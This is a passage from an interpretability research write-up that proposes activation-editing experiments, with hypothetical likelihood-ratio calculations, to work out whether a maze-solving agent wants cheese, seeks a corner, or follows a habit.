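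Copying the activations of a single layer never changed the model's predicted move in 456 runs across three layers. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid text or immediately before the answer. In a control, copying activations between grids with the same correct move left the predicted move unchanged in all 144 runs.

Replacing the activations at all layers was almost bound to work. The rest of the model gets information about the grid only through the activations at the grid text, so replacing all of them is practically the same as giving the model the other grid. Replacing every layer's activations immediately before the answer nearly copies the answer. The cheese vector works at the mouse's starting square for the same kind of reason.

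The single-layer edits could have failed even if the model uses its map. Just before the reasoning, where the probes read the map, the model can still look back at the original grid text, which may override an altered map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across layers, and say that establishing a causal link remains an open challenge. Their scores therefore show that the moves tend to agree with the map the probes read, without establishing that the map produces them.

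The mouse's network is easier to test because all the information it uses to choose a move passes through the layer that Mini and colleagues edited.

### Predicting choices without looking inside

Behaviour on its own can be a good basis for prediction. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, in some cases followed by a second training stage with a different object. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave every object a score s, and modelled the agent's choice between objects A and B as:

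P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each difference in scores is about 1. The difference between A and C is then about 2, so the agent should pick A over C 88% of the time. In 89.7% of cases, this method correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often from a pair left out when fitting the scores. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent about unfamiliar pairs.

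But a low score, like a low success rate for the mouse, may reflect either poor detection or lack of interest. An edit that changes what the network detects can help distinguish these explanations if the experimenter also gives the mouse choices for which they predict different moves.

### A joint experiment for the mouse

For the mouse, the experimenter could use large mazes that all have the same kind of fork. The path up from the fork leads to a dead end, whose last square is the target, while the path down takes a roundabout route to the top-right corner. Like walling up the staircase in the small example maze, this layout distinguishes a mouse that seeks the corner from one with a crude habit of moving up and right.

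The experimenter puts the cheese on the route from the fork to the corner, puts it off that route at the target square, or leaves it out. Each of these setups is tested under four conditions: no edit, the cheese vector subtracted, a location signal written in at the target, and the top-right vector added. For each of the twelve combinations, the experimenter places the mouse at the fork and records the probability that the network assigns to going up.

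When there is real cheese on the way to the corner, the experimenter subtracts the cheese vector for that cheese as well as applying the location signal, so that the real cheese doesn't compete with the false cheese. When the real cheese is already at the target, the location signal strengthens the activation that the cheese normally produces. When the maze has no cheese, the vector to be subtracted comes from the same maze with cheese placed at the target. All these edits need the usual controls for the size, place and specificity of an activation edit.

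| Cheese | Edit | Wants cheese, lacks skill | Seeks the corner | Habit of moving up and right | Several goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On corner route | None | Down | Down | Up | Down |
| On corner route | Cheese vector subtracted | Down, to the usual place | Down | Up | Down |
| On corner route | Signal at target | Up, if it finds the way | Down | Up | Up, if the target is close |
| On corner route | Top-right vector added | Down | Down | Up | Down |
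| At target | None | Up, if it detects the cheese and finds the way | Down | Up | Up, if the cheese is close |
| At target | Cheese vector subtracted | Down, to the usual place | Down | Up | Down |
| At target | Signal at target | Up more often, if it had trouble detecting cheese | Down | Up | Up more often, if a stronger signal activates the cheese goal |
| At target | Top-right vector added | Same as with no edit | Down | Up | Down more often |
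| Absent | None | Down, to the usual place | Down | Up | Down |
| Absent | Cheese vector subtracted | Down, to the usual place | Down | Up | Down |
| Absent | Signal at target | Up, if it finds the way | Down | Up | Up, if the target is close |
| Absent | Top-right vector added | Down, to the usual place | Down | Up | Down |

The two middle hypotheses are easy to test because they predict the same direction in every row. The mouse's ordinary behaviour already makes both unlikely in their pure form. A mouse with a better habit, one that avoids dead ends, would go down in some of these mazes and be harder to tell from one that seeks the corner.

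The other two hypotheses are much harder to separate, because a mouse that wants only cheese and a mouse with several goals often make the same choice. When no cheese is in sight, both go to the corner, one to look for cheese and the other because it wants to be there, so removing the cheese, which seems the most direct test, doesn't tell them apart.

Adding the top-right vector while the cheese is at the target is a better test, particularly in mazes where the unedited mouse goes up to fetch it. A mouse that wants only cheese, and has already detected some, has no reason to go to the corner instead, but one with several goals might well do so. The experimenter should check that the cheese-tracking channels still mark the cheese after the edit, because the vector could also work by obscuring that mark. The vector could disrupt route-finding too, so the experimenter should also check that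 the mouse can still reach the target when the corner branch is walled off.

The experimenter can also adapt the scoring method from the GPT-OSS-20B study by checking whether the cheese-tracking channels mark the cheese's position in each maze where the cheese is at the target and the unedited mouse goes down. Suppose, hypothetically, that they mark it correctly in 80 of 100 such mazes. Poor detection in the first half of the network is then unlikely to explain the mouse's behaviour in those 80. The remaining explanations are poor detection later in the network, bad route-finding or a preference for the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* reports that switching off a single "go up" channel helped the mouse find cheese in the bottom-right corner, so bad route-finding is a serious possibility.

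Another sensible check would be to run each maze along with its mirror image, in which up and right are swapped, to reveal any bias the network has towards one direction.

### Stopped wanting or stopped seeing

Suppose that the cheese is at the target, the experimenter subtracts the cheese vector and the mouse goes down. The edit may have removed the mouse's desire for cheese, or it may have stopped the mouse from seeing this piece. A likelihood ratio measures how well the result separates the two explanations. It is the probability of the result if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the previous odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

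new odds = old odds × P(result | stopped wanting) / P(result | stopped seeing)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. A mouse that has stopped wanting cheese goes down 96% of the time, and one that has stopped seeing it goes down 94% of the time. The ratio is 0.96 / 0.94, or about 1.02, so seeing the mouse go down once raises the probability that it has stopped wanting cheese from 50% to only 50.5%. Even if the mouse went down in 20 separate mazes, the probability would rise only to about 60%. The edit's success reveals little because the edit would almost always work under either explanation.

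Combining cheese on the corner route with a signal at the target is more useful. The experimenter subtracts the vector for the real cheese and writes in false cheese somewhere else. The false cheese should attract the mouse as usual if the subtraction only hid the real cheese, but not if it removed the desire for cheese in general. Suppose the mouse goes up 10% of the time if it has stopped wanting cheese and 70% of the time if it has only stopped seeing the real piece.

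| What the experimenter observes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "stopped wanting" | Probability of "stopped seeing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese at target, vector subtracted, mouse goes down | 0.96 / 0.94 ≈ 1.02 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Cheese on corner route, signal at target, mouse goes up | 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Cheese on corner route, signal at target, mouse goes down | 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 | 75% | 25% |

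A single maze now shifts the odds substantially whichever way the mouse goes. The experimenter could measure the attraction rate instead of assuming 70%, by counting how often the signal draws a mouse with its normal desires in the mazes with no cheese and a signal at the target. The rate could be low for targets far from the route to the corner. If it were only 15%, the mouse's going up would favour "stopped seeing" by just 1.5 to 1, so the experiment should use targets to which the signal reliably draws the mouse.

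The 10% matters just as much. A very strong signal might send even an uninterested mouse up, for example by directly affecting the move computed in the later layers, which would bring the ratio close to 1 again. This is another reason to write in the signal at roughly the strength that real cheese produces.

In this example, "wanting" cheese means having an appetite for it wherever it is. Like the transfer tests between mazes, this experiment can show whether the subtraction removed that appetite or something tied to one place. If it removed something tied to one place, neither test can show whether that thing means "cheese is here" or "go here". This experiment has the advantage of measuring probabilities, whereas the researchers judged the transfer tests by eye.

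### What the existing data cover

Mini and colleagues have already collected data for several of the combinations, though in ordinary mazes and not in ones with the special fork.

| Edit | Cheese on corner route | Cheese off it | Cheese absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Discarded | Reaches cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 runs | Maps of path scores |
| Cheese vector subtracted | None | Median probability of first move to cheese falls from 0.81 to 0.03 in 100 mazes | None |
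| Location signal at target | None | Adding the cheese vector, which doubles the normal mark, has almost no effect in 100 mazes | Average path score 0.647 with one channel, 0.695 with eleven |
| Top-right vector added | None | Corner branch becomes more likely in 100 mazes | One example with the cheese hidden by subtraction |

The column for cheese on the corner route is empty because Mini and colleagues discarded mazes without a decision square. That was sensible for a study of behaviour, but writing in a signal on another branch gives the mouse a choice in those mazes. Their closest experiment to this test resampled the cheese-tracking channels at the decision square, but it used mazes where the cheese and the corner already lay on different branches, and the channels they didn't replace could still carry information about the real cheese.

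The results with the top-right vector are the most relevant to whether the mouse wants only cheese or has several goals. They favour several goals only somewhat, because the published comparison pools mazes in which the mouse was going to fetch the cheese with mazes in which it wasn't. Splitting the same 100 mazes into those two groups would improve the comparison without any new edits.

The filled cells are also hard to compare because they use different measures. One counts complete runs, others give the probability of a single move at the fork, and the retargeting figures are averages over whole routes, which can hide a wrong turn at the fork. Measuring the probability of the first move at the fork in all twelve combinations, in the same mazes, would make the results comparable. This takes one pass through the network per maze and combination, so 1,000 mazes would need 12,000 passes, plus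 those needed to make the vectors.
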